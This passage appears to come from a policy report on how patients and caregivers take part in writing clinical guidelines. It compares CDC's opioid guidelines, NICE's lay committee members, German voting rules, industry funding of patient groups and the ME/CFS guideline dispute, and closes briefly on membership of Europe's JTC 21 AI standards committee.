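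Dowell, Ragan and colleagues (2022) write in *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* that such misuse of the 2016 guideline contributed to untreated pain, severe withdrawal symptoms, overdoses and suicidal behaviour. A pain specialist writing in ASRA's *The 2016 CDC Opioid Prescribing Guideline for Chronic Pain* (2021) recalls that reports of harm led a group of colleagues to ask the federal health department to protect patients from forced dose reductions.

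Patients had a limited say in the 2016 guideline, and it came late. CDC staff drafted the recommendations and took them to a group of experts in June 2015. The group included specialists, primary care societies, state officials and a methodologist, but patients are not in the published list of categories. In September, CDC presented the main recommendations in two webinars and accepted comments until the day after the second. It counted about 765 participants and more than 1,200 comments. CDC also sent the full draft to a review group of professional societies and community and advocacy organisations. A later public consultation drew more than 4,350 comments.

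A patient representative finally joined a workgroup in January 2016. CDC's advisory board called for the workgroup on 7 January and discussed its report three weeks later. CDC kept the final decision rather than leaving it to the experts or the workgroup.

Earlier participation may not have prevented the harm. A patient on a high dose might have asked in June 2015 what the figure of 90 meant for people already above it, which could have led to a clearer recommendation. But the guideline already advised clinicians not to dismiss patients and to reduce doses slowly, for instance by 10% a month for people who had taken high doses for years. Legislators, insurers and pharmacies went further than the text, and a patient on a guideline panel has no vote on an insurer's rules. There was also strong pressure to reduce overdose deaths, and opioid prescribing had been falling since 2012, before the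 guideline appeared.

The people who wrote the guideline have an obvious interest in blaming its users, and it is fair to ask why they didn't foresee that officials would turn a single number into a limit. Still, little was known about what happens when physically dependent patients reduce a high dose. People affected by opioids also had different interests from one another. The public comments came from patients in chronic pain and from families who had lost someone to an overdose, and higher doses do carry a higher risk of overdose. More seats for affected people would not have settled where to draw the line. CDC may have missed a chance to spot the problem by involving them late and in limited ways, but that alone cannot explain the harm.

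CDC sought comments much earlier for the 2022 revision, before drafting the new text, and received 5,392. In September 2020, staff held individual conversations with 42 patients, 21 caregivers and 43 clinicians, selected at random from 973 people who had responded to a public notice. A 23-member workgroup, which included patients, caregivers and family members, held 11 meetings, seven to discuss the draft. The public then had 60 days to comment on a revised version and sent about 5,500 comments. This was still mostly consultation, since the workgroup commented on a text CDC had written, and CDC decided what to change.

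The new text addresses the earlier misuse. The recommendation on raising doses no longer contains a number. Under another, clinicians should not stop opioids abruptly unless there are signs of a life-threatening problem, such as an impending overdose. The guideline also warns against policies that are presented as following it but could harm patients.

Patients and caregivers may have contributed to these changes, because misuse of the 2016 guideline was one of the themes of the conversations. But CDC also had five new evidence reviews and recent studies of rapid dose reductions. Dowell and Chou, who co-wrote the 2022 guideline, had said in 2019, more than a year before the conversations, that the 2016 guideline did "not support stopping opioid use abruptly".

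## How does medicine bring patients and caregivers in?

When the CDC wrote its 2016 opioid guideline, a patient representative joined two months before publication. At NICE, lay members normally apply for an advertised post and join before the committee's first meeting. NICE publishes its rules for recruiting, training and paying them in enough detail for another organisation to copy.

According to NICE's *Decision-making committees*, a committee for a single guideline or a group of related ones usually has 13 to 15 members. Nine to 11 are practitioners or other professionals, and at least two are lay members. NICE may appoint more lay members when the scope is large, the guideline covers all ages, or personal choice matters a great deal.

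### Applying for a lay seat

When NICE recruits patients to a committee, its *Appointments to advisory committees policy and procedure* (2026) requires staff to advertise the vacancy on NICE's website unless a director agrees to an exception. Staff should also consider how to reach groups that have rarely sat on committees, for instance through social media or paid advertisements. They can invite suitable people to apply, but those people go through the same selection as everyone else.

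The driver fills in an online form and, unlike clinicians, doesn't need to send a CV. NICE's people and communities team, which supports lay members, makes a longlist. Two people, usually the committee's chair or vice chair and a member of NICE's staff, then score each application from 0 to 5 against published criteria. One criterion is whether the applicant can interpret several complex sets of data. For lay applicants, the scorers judge this on experience, not qualifications.

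Shortlisted applicants attend an interview, online or in person, where everyone gets the same core questions. The interviewers consider how clearly applicants think and argue, how open they are to other views, and why they want the role. NICE also asks for one reference. If a good candidate narrowly misses out, NICE can offer them a similar vacancy within six months without a new application.

This is a fair way to choose between applicants, but it favours people who interview well and are comfortable with data. The Quebec trial ended up with a similar bias towards better-educated patients.

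NICE does not allow lay members to have a professional background in the topic, so a retired neurologist with epilepsy could not be a lay member for an epilepsy guideline. It also appoints lay members as individuals, so someone who belongs to an epilepsy charity does not speak for it. NICE expects lay members to reflect a wide range of experiences besides their own. German panels more often rely on self-help groups to nominate someone. A nominee has an organisation to consult and answer to, but an open advertisement can attract people who have never joined one.

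### Declaring interests

When they apply to NICE, patients and caregivers must declare any relevant interests from the past 12 months, and they must update the declaration before and at each meeting. NICE (2018) sets out these rules in a policy last revised in November 2025. Having the condition, or a relative with it, does not count as an interest. Treating illness as a conflict of interest would exclude the people NICE is trying to recruit.

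Shares in a drug company do count, as do a senior post in a charity, membership of a pressure group and a published opinion on the question. NICE can respond in three ways:

- The member takes part fully, and NICE publishes the interest.
- The member joins the discussion but not the decision.
- The member takes no part in that topic.

NICE should not appoint anyone who would probably miss more than half of the committee's discussions. Working for a charity would not usually keep a member out of a meeting, but it might if the charity had taken a clear position on the question being discussed. The decision is harder when the member's charity accepts money from drug companies.

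### Training and payment

All new members receive an induction on how NICE writes review questions, appraises evidence, uses economics and words recommendations. Lay members get additional training, partly from people who have served in the role, and an adviser they can turn to throughout. Chairs must attend their own induction, which covers how to make sure lay members can contribute. Without it, even trained lay members would depend on a chair who may not notice when they can't follow the discussion. The Guidelines International Network's toolkit has a chapter on how NICE prepares its chairs.

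NICE's *Non-Staff Reimbursement Policy* (2024) gives these rates for meetings of more than four hours. Shorter meetings pay half.

| Person attending | Rate per full-day meeting |
|---|---|
| Lay member with a part in the decision | £300 |
| Patient or caregiver who only gives testimony | £150 |
| Nurse or similar health professional | Up to £300, to the employer |
| Self-employed GP | £600 |
| Chair, if NICE pays them directly | £700 |
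| GP practice that needs a replacement doctor | Up to £1,000, to the practice |

The fee covers reading and preparation too, so if the driver spends two days on the papers for a one-day meeting, he earns £100 a day. A guideline takes between two and 15 meetings. If each lasts one full day, fees for two lay members total between £1,200 and £9,000, not counting training, staff support and expenses.

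NICE also covers costs that might otherwise stop people from taking part. It books and pays for travel, so members don't have to wait for a refund. It pays for registered childcare and for a professional carer, either to accompany a member or to take over the member's own caring duties. People who rely on a friend or relative instead can claim a flat £25. NICE's *Payments and expenses* also lists sign-language interpreters, support workers for people with learning disabilities, and up to £50 for equipment for online meetings.

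The authorities count the fees as income when they calculate state benefits, so a person too ill to work could lose money by accepting a fee. Members can claim a smaller fee or none, and NICE can refer them to a specialist adviser, but it cannot change the benefit rules.

### Inside the committee

Members usually receive papers at least five working days before a meeting. All members have equal status, and the chair should check that everyone understands the terminology and that lay members have time to speak.

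Committees seldom vote. When they do, NICE's *Guideline committee Terms of Reference and Standing Orders* require an anonymous vote, decided by a simple majority of the members present who have no conflict of interest. The chair breaks ties. If all 15 members of a committee vote, two lay members need six others to vote with them to win. A quorum is half the committee, rounded up, so eight of the 15 could hold a valid meeting with no lay member present. But the standing orders call for an appropriate spread of interests at each meeting, and the chair can adjourn if it is missing.

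Lay members have more influence when the committee works by consensus, because every member has to endorse each recommendation. If a member refuses, the committee must record the reasons for the disagreement and choose wording that reflects the uncertainty. A lay member who would lose a vote can therefore still affect the text by refusing to endorse it, though doing this in a room of specialists takes some confidence.

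Members of these committees must attend every meeting and cannot send a deputy, which is hard on people whose illness is unpredictable. They must not speak publicly against the committee's recommendations or comment on the draft as stakeholders. They also sign a confidentiality agreement that can cover draft recommendations. Confidentiality allows members to speak frankly, but the driver cannot show a confidential draft to other people with epilepsy to find out whether his experience is typical.

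### Comments and published replies

Patient organisations can make up for some of this because they comment from outside the committee. They first comment on the scope, which sets out the people, treatments and main outcomes a guideline will cover. According to NICE's *The scope*, registered organisations have two to four weeks to comment on the draft scope of a new guideline. NICE asks them, among other things, whether the outcomes match what matters to people with the condition. Staff check the list of registered organisations for obvious gaps, and may hold a workshop first if the topic is unfamiliar or complicated.

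This is probably the most useful time to comment. NICE changes a published scope only in exceptional circumstances, so a charity that first mentions fatigue when it sees the draft guideline may be years too late. Small updates to a scope usually go ahead without consultation.

Each organisation can send one set of comments on the draft guideline, on a standard form and without attachments. NICE's *The validation process for draft guidelines, and dealing with stakeholder comments* requires each published reply to make clear whether the committee changed the guideline as a result and, if not, why. If an organisation points to a study that the reviewers should have found, the developers must consider adding it.

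The committee can reject every comment, but it must publish its reasons. People who write in as individuals do not get this explanation. An organisation without a committee room or a budget for lay members could still publish reasons for rejecting comments.

NICE has begun to involve patients before the formal consultation. According to a NICE progress report (2025), two lay members now sit on the board that chooses topics, and people with lived experience help with the early scoping of some priority guidelines.

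### When two seats are too few

Khabsa and colleagues looked at guideline developers' manuals and found that panel membership was the most common way to engage people. A panel can seat only a few patients, but there are several ways to hear from more.

One way is to give patients a panel of their own, as the American College of Rheumatology did. Ten patients have less reason to defer to doctors when no doctors vote beside them, and the College could train them together. Its patients didn't notice that side effects were missing until they had the finished evidence tables, so anyone copying the method should convene the patient panel when choosing outcomes, and again before the main panel votes. Somebody also has to report the patient panel's results to the main panel, as the two patients on the College's lupus voting panels did.

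Surveys are better for finding out how common a view is. Two lay members can give two opinions on how bad a major bleed is compared with a clot, while a survey of 500 people on blood-thinning drugs would show how much opinions vary, which affects how strong a GRADE recommendation can be. Surveys can also collect stories. For an assessment of technology for people with tics and Tourette syndrome, NICE turned more than 1,500 survey responses into a digital story for the committee about how the conditions affect daily life, social life, education and mental health.

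Starting with existing research is cheaper. Reviewers can search for studies of patients' preferences the same way they search for trials, as the Saudi teams did, and turn to a survey or interviews if they find too little. NICE occasionally commissions its own research on these preferences, and the committee treats the results as part of the evidence. If reviewers rely on published studies, they may find that no one has researched the question that matters to patients.

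*Community engagement in health guidelines and other normative products* (Bohren, Zahroh and colleagues, 2025) reviews 258 studies, excluding those in which only one or two community members joined a panel. Surveys, workshops and panel seats were the most common methods. Community members less often helped set the scope, so even developers who involve many people tend to do so after settling the main questions.

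### The online Delphi

The Delphi method is between a survey and a meeting. Participants rate a list of statements, see a summary of everyone's anonymous ratings, and rate the statements again. Guideline developers have mostly used it with professionals. NICE allows it for gathering wider views on good practice when a search finds no evidence.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, worked with the patient organisation Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy on an online version for patients and caregivers. They tried it on care recommendations for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that mainly affects boys and gradually destroys their muscles. It has three rounds:

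1. Participants rate how important and how acceptable each recommendation is, and explain their ratings.
2. They see how their ratings compare with the group's and discuss the differences anonymously on a message board.
3. They rate the recommendations again, changing their answers if they wish.

Asking about importance and acceptability separately helps a guideline panel see why support for a recommendation has fallen, which a single overall rating would not show. Suppose the recommendation is a yearly heart scan, and the median rating in the first round is 8 out of 9 on both scales. In the discussion, several parents explain that the nearest suitable scanner is four hours away and that their sons find the journey exhausting. In the last round, importance stays at 8 but acceptability falls to 5. The panel now knows that families want the scan but have trouble getting to it, so it might recommend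 combining the scan with another hospital visit.

The method suits people who cannot travel or sit through a seven-hour meeting, and it can include dozens of them. Anonymity also makes it easier to disagree. But participants need internet access and must be comfortable reading and writing. They also react to recommendations someone else has drafted, so they may never get to say that the guideline is about the wrong thing. Although participants deliberate with each other, this is still consultation unless they also have seats on the guideline panel.

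### People with no organisation

Registered stakeholders and nominated representatives both depend on organisations, which people with short or stigmatised illnesses often lack. NICE has a network of 424 individuals as well as one of 300 voluntary organisations, and it can aim advertisements at particular groups. For its 2022 opioid guideline, CDC published a notice and chose interviewees at random from the people who replied. Random selection prevents staff from picking the most agreeable volunteers, but it still leaves out people who never saw the notice.

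For some groups, an intermediary works better. When NICE wrote its guideline on child abuse and neglect, it commissioned the charity Against Violence and Abuse to recruit a reference group of young people and run its meetings. The group worked as a subgroup of the committee. A charity that already knows how to talk to young people about abuse is better placed to do this safely than a team of evidence reviewers. Developers of an appendicitis guideline could simply ask surgical wards to pass an invitation to recent patients.

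### Caregivers who speak for patients

Some patients, such as babies and most people with advanced dementia, cannot take part even with a good intermediary. Caregivers then have to speak for them, but NICE's rules suggest trying other options before concluding that a patient cannot contribute.

Staff working on a guideline about children, or about people with a learning disability or cognitive impairment, should plan from the start how to involve them. With specialist support, NICE can sometimes appoint people aged 16 to 18 or people with a learning disability to the committee. Others can join a reference group or comment on selected draft recommendations. Children of any age can give testimony, by video or in private if necessary. A child who attends a meeting must come with a parent or another responsible adult. Staff should take expert advice on the ethics before asking anyone to take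 part.

When a caregiver speaks for a patient, the panel has to separate information about the patient from information about the caregiver. For example, a drug might calm a man with dementia at night but make him drowsy all day. His wife can describe what he used to enjoy and how he behaves on the drug, and she can also say that she hasn't slept properly for a year. Her exhaustion matters too, because a guideline that ignored it might recommend care at home that no family could sustain. But if the panel records only that "the lay member supported the drug", nobody can tell whose benefit she had in mind.

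A panel could avoid this by asking her both what her husband would choose and what each option would mean for her. It could then list the caregiver's sleep, health and lost income as separate outcomes. Reserving one seat for a patient and another for a caregiver would also help. NICE counts both as lay members, so a committee can meet the minimum of two with no caregivers or with only caregivers. NICE has made better involvement of caregivers one of its priorities for 2025/26.

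### Checklists for planning and reporting

Developers who want to combine these methods can get practical advice from the Guidelines International Network's GIN Public toolkit. It includes chapters on choosing a strategy, involving patients in systematic reviews, writing patient versions, and keeping people involved in "living" guidelines, which developers update continually.

A newer tool, *The GIN-McMaster Guideline Development Checklist extension for engagement* (Petkovic, Magwood and colleagues, 2025), extends a checklist of 146 steps in 18 topics to help developers decide whom to involve and how. It identifies ten groups with an interest in guidelines, including patients, the public, clinicians, those who pay for care, and companies that make health products. For each topic, it includes guidance on whether to engage each group and whether its members should give advice or share in the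 decision.

This last distinction is the most useful part, because a developer using the extension has to decide, topic by topic, whether patients will have any say in the outcome. A developer who only promises to "involve patients throughout" can keep that promise with a series of surveys.

The team behind the guidance belongs to the MuSE Consortium, an international group that studies engagement in health research and guidelines. The team drew on two scoping reviews, two systematic reviews, 195 survey responses and 43 interviews, according to the consortium's *MuSE Newsletter* (2025). The 26 co-leads, who represented the ten groups, agreed on the final version. The guidance is therefore a well-informed consensus about good practice, but nobody has yet shown that guidelines written with it are better. It treats caregivers as part of the patient group, according to *GIN-McMaster Guideline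 Development Checklist extension for engagement*, a conference abstract on the project by Akl, Concannon and colleagues. Developers still have to decide when patients and caregivers need separate seats.

Guideline developers can use the RIGHT-MuSE checklist, published in June 2026, to report how they engaged patients and other interest holders. A panel of 25 people from various interest groups agreed on its 11 items. *Reporting interest holder engagement in practice guidelines* groups them into five areas: the guidance developers followed, their methods of engagement, the characteristics of the people they engaged, how they evaluated the engagement, and how they managed conflicts of interest. Developers have not yet used the checklist widely. If they did, readers could compare the role patients were supposed to have with the one they got.

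### Which procedure answers which barrier?

A 2026 Campbell review identified 23 barriers to engagement in guideline development and 28 facilitators. Its protocol required every included study to report primary data on at least one step of the GIN-McMaster checklist. The review covers all interested groups, not only patients and caregivers. Its count of barriers does not show which ones hinder engagement most.

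Some barriers involve attitudes and expectations. In an earlier summary of its reviews, the MuSE Consortium describes patients who joined a panel hoping to change their own care, and working groups that left patients out because the topic seemed too complex. Other barriers are practical. The table pairs these, and several problems that NICE's lay members reported, with the procedures that address them.

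| Barrier | Procedure | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patients expect the panel to deal with their own care | Role description, interview and induction | Little help for people who only answer a survey |
| Professionals consider the topic too complex for patients | A minimum number of lay seats, with training | Developers may ignore the minimum, as many did in Germany |
| The evidence review omits outcomes that matter to patients | Patients and their organisations help with the scope | Later suggestions rarely change the scope |
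| Papers are late, long and technical | A deadline for papers, and a chair who checks terminology | Depends on staff and chairs following the rules |
| Professionals' views carry more weight | Equal status, consensus, or a separate patient panel | Two lay members can feel outnumbered |
| Illness, caring duties or low income keep people away | Fees, care costs and an online Delphi | Fees can reduce state benefits |
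| Patients have no organisation | Open advertisements, public notices and intermediaries | Confident people are more likely to apply |

NICE has nearly all of these procedures, and its lay members still face the barriers. In its exit surveys of lay members, the share who rated their experience as good or excellent fell from 95% (19 of 20 respondents) in 2023/24 to 79% (15 of 19) a year later. These numbers are so small that bad experiences on a few committees could account for the drop.

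The complaints are more informative than the percentages. Some lay members said papers had arrived late, although NICE has a deadline for them. Others felt that practitioners' voices counted for more, although all members have equal status. Others felt that important outcomes were missing because nobody had involved them in scoping. Those who had a good experience mentioned inclusive chairing, support from staff, and seeing their own influence in the guidance. NICE now asks for feedback while a committee is still working, so staff have a chance to fix problems before the guideline is finished.

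## How does patient participation fail?

German guideline groups average 33 members and often include only one patient. These patients are more isolated than NICE's lay members, who usually sit in pairs on much smaller committees.

### One vote in 33

The German association of medical societies sets the voting rules in its guideline manual, AWMF (2020). Only members with a mandate from an organisation can vote. The group adopts a recommendation if more than 75% of votes favour it. The guideline reports agreement above 95% as a "strong consensus" and agreement between 75% and 95% as a "consensus". A revision of the manual, AWMF (2025), kept these thresholds.

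The table shows how many members must vote no to change either result, if everyone in the group votes.

| Voters | No votes needed to lose "strong consensus" | No votes needed to block the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (smallest German group) | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 5 |
| 33 (average) | 2 | 9 |
| 118 (largest) | 6 | 30 |

In an average group of 33, a patient who casts the only no vote cannot change the label, because agreement is still 97% (32 of 33). If two patients vote no, agreement falls to 94% (31 of 33) and the label changes. To block the recommendation, they would need seven other members to vote no with them.

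Often only part of the group votes. Methodologists and individual experts may attend without a vote, and members who abstain because of a conflict of interest don't count towards the total. If this leaves 20 voters out of 33, one patient can remove the "strong consensus" label but still needs four allies to block anything. Some patients may have no vote. Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues could confirm that patients had voting rights in 98 of the 107 guidelines with patient members, and that patients voted in 93.

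Almost everyone in such a group is outnumbered. A delegate from a society of physiotherapists also has one vote, and under the 75% threshold, any nine members can block a recommendation. But a doctor who objects can probably find eight allies more easily than a patient can, because doctors share training and vocabulary and often know each other.

A member who loses the vote may still be able to reach the guideline's readers. Under the German rules, a medical society that disagrees can publish a "special vote" in the guideline, giving a specific alternative recommendation and the reasons for it. It can also have the methods report record that it took part but does not support the final text. The rules on dissent describe these as options for medical societies and do not mention patient organisations. If patient organisations had the same right, a lone patient with 3% of the vote could have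 more influence by publishing a reasoned dissent than by voting.

### Influence without votes

Counting votes probably understates what patients can do, because members settle much of a guideline in discussion. Orduhan, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Involvement in the Development of Clinical Practice Guidelines*, interviewed 23 people who had represented patients on top-class German guidelines. Most were satisfied with being part of the group, and one said the value of a consensus conference was the exchange between its members. The examples they gave of their influence were about the guidelines' text. One was proud of supplying the wording on how patient organisations can help people make decisions.

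Their experiences varied widely, though. Some worked on every step, including the questions and the processing of studies, and one described "partners cooperating on an equal footing". Others had little to do, and one felt like a "token figure or a fig leaf for patient legitimacy".

Patient participation can fail through tokenism, where a guideline developer includes patients but gives them no means to influence the result. Tokenism is hard to detect from outside because a count of guidelines with patient members doesn't distinguish patients who had influence from those who didn't, and both may have the same voting rights. A better test is whether the patient joined before the group chose its outcomes, could follow the discussion, and can point to something that changed because of their input.

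Speaking time is another possible measure, but equal shares are the wrong standard for judging it. Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues cite a systematic review in which patients had at most 5% of the speaking time at guideline meetings, or nine minutes of a three-hour meeting. If 33 people shared that meeting equally, each would get about five and a half minutes, so one patient who used all nine would have more than an equal share. That could still be too little, because thirty doctors can divide the clinical arguments among themselves, while the patient may be the only person in the room who knows what the treatment is like to live with.

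The interviewees said it helped them to speak when they had preparation, the company of other patient representatives, and moderators who kept summarising and translating. One remembered a chair who told the two patient representatives that the group needed their experience. Technical language and deference made speaking harder. One interviewee tended to assume that the health professionals knew better, and another recalled being the only woman among men in suits and hardly daring to say anything. Online meetings help people who are too ill to travel, but one participant found that people on a call of ten or twenty easily forget that someone else is there.

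Patient-only groups may also help, alongside better support in mixed groups. In earlier interview studies in Finland and Australia, patients often preferred patient-only groups. The German participants preferred to sit with the professionals, but Orduhan and colleagues point out that most of them had never tried a patient-only group.

### Who ends up in the seat

Having only one patient seat also affects who is willing to take it. In *Recommendations for patient engagement in guideline development panels* (Armstrong, Mullins and colleagues, 2017), 15 Americans with no experience of guidelines discussed what would make them comfortable on a panel. Some would have been happy to be the only patient, while others found the idea intimidating. Those at ease with it were older and had more experience with doctors or groups. The sample is tiny, but one would expect a single seat among many doctors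 to attract mostly confident people.

The German interviewees fit this description. Their mean age was 63, and the youngest was 48. Nineteen of the 23 had a university degree or a doctorate, all were native German speakers, and 14 had worked on more than two guidelines. Only one described themselves as a family member of a patient. Six had no experience of the condition their guideline covered, and another seven had experience of the conditions covered by some of their guidelines but not others.

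These figures can't be generalised to all German patient representatives. The researchers recruited mainly through organisations that had already nominated people for at least two guidelines, and the organisations chose whom to contact. This would favour regular participants, who may also be more satisfied than people who took part once and left. Still, Orduhan and colleagues think the sample may reflect who usually takes part.

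Several interviewees worried about who was missing. One argued that it was unacceptable to exclude people with aphasia, who have lost some of their ability to speak or find words, often after a stroke. The same person wanted panels to give outcomes for relatives the same weight as outcomes for patients. One participant also raised the issue of money, asking who would go to work and then volunteer for another five or six hours a day.

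The 2025 revision of the German rules begins to address this by naming relatives and people with lived experience among those whose perspective a guideline should include. AWMF says it made this change because most guideline groups already mention relatives explicitly. That is hard to reconcile with how rarely researchers could identify family members in the groups that developed top-class guidelines.

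Defenders of the current system can fairly reply that one or two people can never be a representative sample, and that nobody asks whether the panel's cardiologist is typical of cardiologists. An experienced advocate may have heard from hundreds of patients and can read an evidence table. One interviewee thought that someone who spoke only about their own situation was not a true patient representative. Conversely, some patients held back because they did not consider themselves suitable representatives, according to a research summary on the website of Cochrane, a network that reviews health research.

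This defence works better for some tasks than others. A well-connected advocate can tell a panel that patients in rural areas cannot get to a weekly infusion, but is a poor guide to how patients in general weigh benefits against harms. A retired 63-year-old graduate may feel differently about a risk 20 years away than a 30-year-old who works night shifts. The panel needs a survey or existing research on preferences to learn how views vary. German developers hardly ever use either; Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues found such methods in three of 135 guidelines.

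### Money from drug companies

The interviewees who spoke well of their patient organisations had good reason to, since these organisations train and brief people and give them confidence, often because the guideline developer does not. But this work takes money, and much of it comes from companies that sell the treatments under discussion.

The best English figures on industry funding of patient organisations come from NICE's technology appraisals, which decide whether the National Health Service must provide a drug or other treatment. In *Financial interests of patient organisations contributing to technology assessment*, Mandeville, Barker and colleagues (2019) traced the funding of 53 patient organisations that had contributed to 41 appraisals published in 2015 and 2016. They searched the organisations' accounts and websites, companies' disclosures and an industry database, then asked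 the organisations to check the results. Thirty-eight of the 53 (72%) had taken money from the treatment's manufacturer or a competitor in the year they contributed to the appraisal or the year before.

NICE's committees knew about only 30 of the 144 financial interests that the researchers found (21%). NICE's policy did not require disclosure of 71 of the other 114, because it asked for a declaration only when an organisation nominated someone to give evidence in person. A charity could send written evidence about a drug without mentioning that the drug's manufacturer had paid for its annual conference. The policy did cover the remaining 43 interests, but the committees still didn't hear about them. Even if the policy had covered every contribution, committees might have known about only 101 of the 144 (70%) unless compliance had also improved.

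It is much less clear whether the money changed any decisions. Mandeville and colleagues tested whether NICE was more likely to recommend a treatment when a patient organisation had a financial interest the committee did not know about. The result was inconclusive, and they had too few cases to detect a moderate effect. The question would be hard to answer even with more data, because patients with a serious illness have their own reasons to want a new drug, and an organisation with no industry funding might have told NICE the same thing.

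Companies have less reason to use patient groups to influence a guideline than an appraisal, because a guideline may cover dozens of treatments, while an appraisal can decide a single product's sales in England. Less is known about how often they try to influence guidelines. But the same charities advise on both, and the problem is not limited to England. Mandeville and colleagues cite an American survey in which patient organisations received 45% of their income from industry on average.

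Disclosure, combined with limits on who may vote, is a better remedy than excluding every organisation that takes industry money. On the English figures, exclusion would have left NICE with 15 of the 53 organisations, and some diseases with nobody to speak for them. It would also hold patients to a stricter standard than doctors, who can have conflicts of interest and still contribute. Germany's 2025 revision gives more precise advice on handling moderate and high conflicts, and under it, guideline coordinators should not take up work for industry while writing a guideline.

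Disclosing their funding may help patient groups themselves, because a committee that knows who funds a charity can concentrate on what the charity has to say. *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare*, a rapid review, describes interviews with people who assessed cancer drugs in Canada. The assessors valued patients' submissions that contained information they couldn't get elsewhere, such as which trade-offs patients would accept, and thought less of submissions that were emotional or not transparent.

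In its reply (2019) in the *BMJ*, NICE welcomed the findings and acknowledged that the organisations it works with may receive funding from life sciences companies. Practice has been slower to change. *How are patient inputs considered in HTA*, an analysis of 15 NICE appraisals of treatments for ultra-rare diseases, found reported ties between patient organisations and the manufacturer in eight. In five of the 15, NICE's form had a question about links with the tobacco industry but none about industry funding. The analysis could not establish what NICE does with the answers, or when a financial tie would exclude an organisation.

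### Did patients override the evidence on chronic fatigue?

Some doctors worry instead that patients will have too much influence and that panels will recommend what patients want rather than what the trials support. Critics of NICE's 2021 guideline on chronic fatigue syndrome see it as an example.

Chronic fatigue syndrome, also known as myalgic encephalomyelitis or ME/CFS, causes severe fatigue that usually gets worse after even slight exertion. Its cause is unknown, and there is no diagnostic test. In 2007, NICE recommended that people with mild or moderate illness be offered graded exercise therapy, in which patients increase their activity step by step, and cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment. Many patients reported that these treatments, particularly the exercise, had not helped or had harmed them. An internal review in 2017 concluded that no new evidence justified a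 revision, but NICE decided to revise the guideline anyway.

The new committee included clinicians and people with lived experience of the illness. Lay members were probably well short of a majority, as on other NICE committees. Even so, the committee reversed the advice on exercise. It said clinicians should no longer offer any programme of fixed increases in activity, and should offer cognitive behavioural therapy only as support, not as a cure.

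Three clinicians resigned from the committee before publication. NICE had planned to publish the guideline in August 2021 but paused at the last moment because professional bodies opposed it. It held a meeting with patient and professional groups in October and published the guideline later that month. Four medical royal colleges objected that the exercise therapy the guideline described was not the personalised kind that clinics provided.

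The most detailed criticism is *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence* (White, Abbey and colleagues, 2023), which lists eight alleged errors. Three of its 51 authors, Peter White, Trudie Chalder and Michael Sharpe, led PACE, the largest trial of these treatments, so they were also defending their own work. Most of the argument is about three choices.

One dispute is over the definition of the illness. The committee required patients to have post-exertional malaise, a worsening of symptoms after activity, before a doctor could diagnose ME/CFS. Most trials had not required this, so the reviewers marked them down as indirect, GRADE's term for evidence from people who may differ from those the guideline is for. White and colleagues object that about 85% of the participants in eight trials had the symptom anyway. NICE did check whether the symptom affected the results,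 but counted only trials in which more than 94% of participants had it. Vink and Partyka-Vink reply in *The PACE Trial's GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature* (2025) that NICE did not redefine the illness, and that a group of doctors had done so in the 1990s. Spreag, Sylvester and Bailey, who represent a patient organisation, also call the charge unfounded in *The ME community support NICE and reject the misguided attack*.

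NICE also had to choose when to measure the benefit. In PACE, patients who received either treatment were doing better than the others after 12 months, when the researchers had planned to compare them. After two and a half years, the groups no longer differed. NICE used the later result, but by then 44% of the participants had received a further course of one of the trial's treatments, so the comparison no longer isolated the effect of the original ones. This is one of the critics' better points, because long-term results matter to patients but don't justify leaving out the earlier ones.

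Patients' accounts made the most difference to the third choice, which concerned harm. White and colleagues say that trials found no more harm after graded exercise than after other treatments, although more people in the exercise groups dropped out of follow-up (11% against 7%). The committee gave more weight to surveys and interviews in which patients described getting worse. *What Primary Care Practitioners Need to Know about the New NICE Guideline*, which defends the result, accepts that this evidence was low quality but notes that it was consistent and matched the committee's clinical and lived experience. Surveys can pick up harms that a trial did not measure, or that happen to people too ill to join one, but they cannot show that the exercise caused the decline or how often this happens.

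The committee's chair and three colleagues answered in the same journal in 2024. They argued that the critics had misread the guideline or misunderstood how NICE works.

The two sides disagree less about the quality of the evidence than their language suggests. White and colleagues list ten reviews published since 2007 in support of the treatments. One of the most recent, from 2022, found small to moderate benefits but rated the strength of the evidence as low. It also found that trials had reported little about harms and had not adequately studied severely affected patients. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when a treatment has a modest, uncertain benefit and an uncertain but possibly serious harm. That is a question of values, which patients have every right to help answer.

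The critics have a stronger case that the advice is too firm. Weak evidence normally leads to a conditional recommendation under GRADE. A flat instruction not to offer a treatment makes sense only if the committee thought the possible harm was serious enough to justify an exception.

Patients did not override the evidence. NICE's technical staff reviewed the trials, and the committee's clinicians shared in the decision. According to *The Updated NICE Guidance Exposed the Serious Flaws*, the American Institute of Medicine and the Dutch Health Council had already reached similar conclusions in 2015 and 2018. Patients' reports probably did help change the advice on exercise from yes to no. If so, this is one of the clearest cases of patients influencing a recommendation, though it is still unclear whether the result was better for them.

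A right to publish dissent would have helped here too. NICE's committee members may not speak publicly against their committee's recommendations, so a clinician who could not accept the text had few options besides resigning. Under the German rules for medical societies, the dissenters could have set out their alternative and their reasons in the guideline itself, and readers could have compared the two positions.

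### What better procedure has changed

Formal procedures have done more to bring patients into guideline development, as the rise in German participation suggests, than to support them once they are involved. A German interview study from 2014 found that patient representatives needed training and a clearly defined role. Orduhan and colleagues heard the same requests more than a decade later, and report that fewer than 40% of guideline organisations internationally train the people they involve.

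Disclosure of industry funding has probably improved, since NICE now asks about it in at least some organisations that send only written evidence. Undisclosed funding is also the easiest of these problems to fix, because developers need to do little more than ask the right question on every form and check the answers. Narrow representation has changed least. Open advertisements and fees remove some obstacles, but hearing from night-shift workers or people with aphasia requires seeking them out, which few developers do.

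## Who writes Europe's AI standards, and who is left out?

NICE publishes the names of its guideline committee members, but CEN and CENELEC don't do this for JTC 21, their joint committee on AI standards. People who want to know whether industry dominates JTC 21 have to rely on two incomplete counts, which appear to contradict each other.

### What JTC 21 does and who can join

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, almost two years before the European Commission formally asked for standards to support the AI Act. One of its five working groups advises on strategy. The other four write standards on operations (such as risk management), engineering (such as bias), "foundational and societal" matters (such as human oversight), and cybersecurity.

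The Commission did not send the request to ETSI, the third recognised standards body. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, reports in *Bias baked in* (2025) that this was because American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

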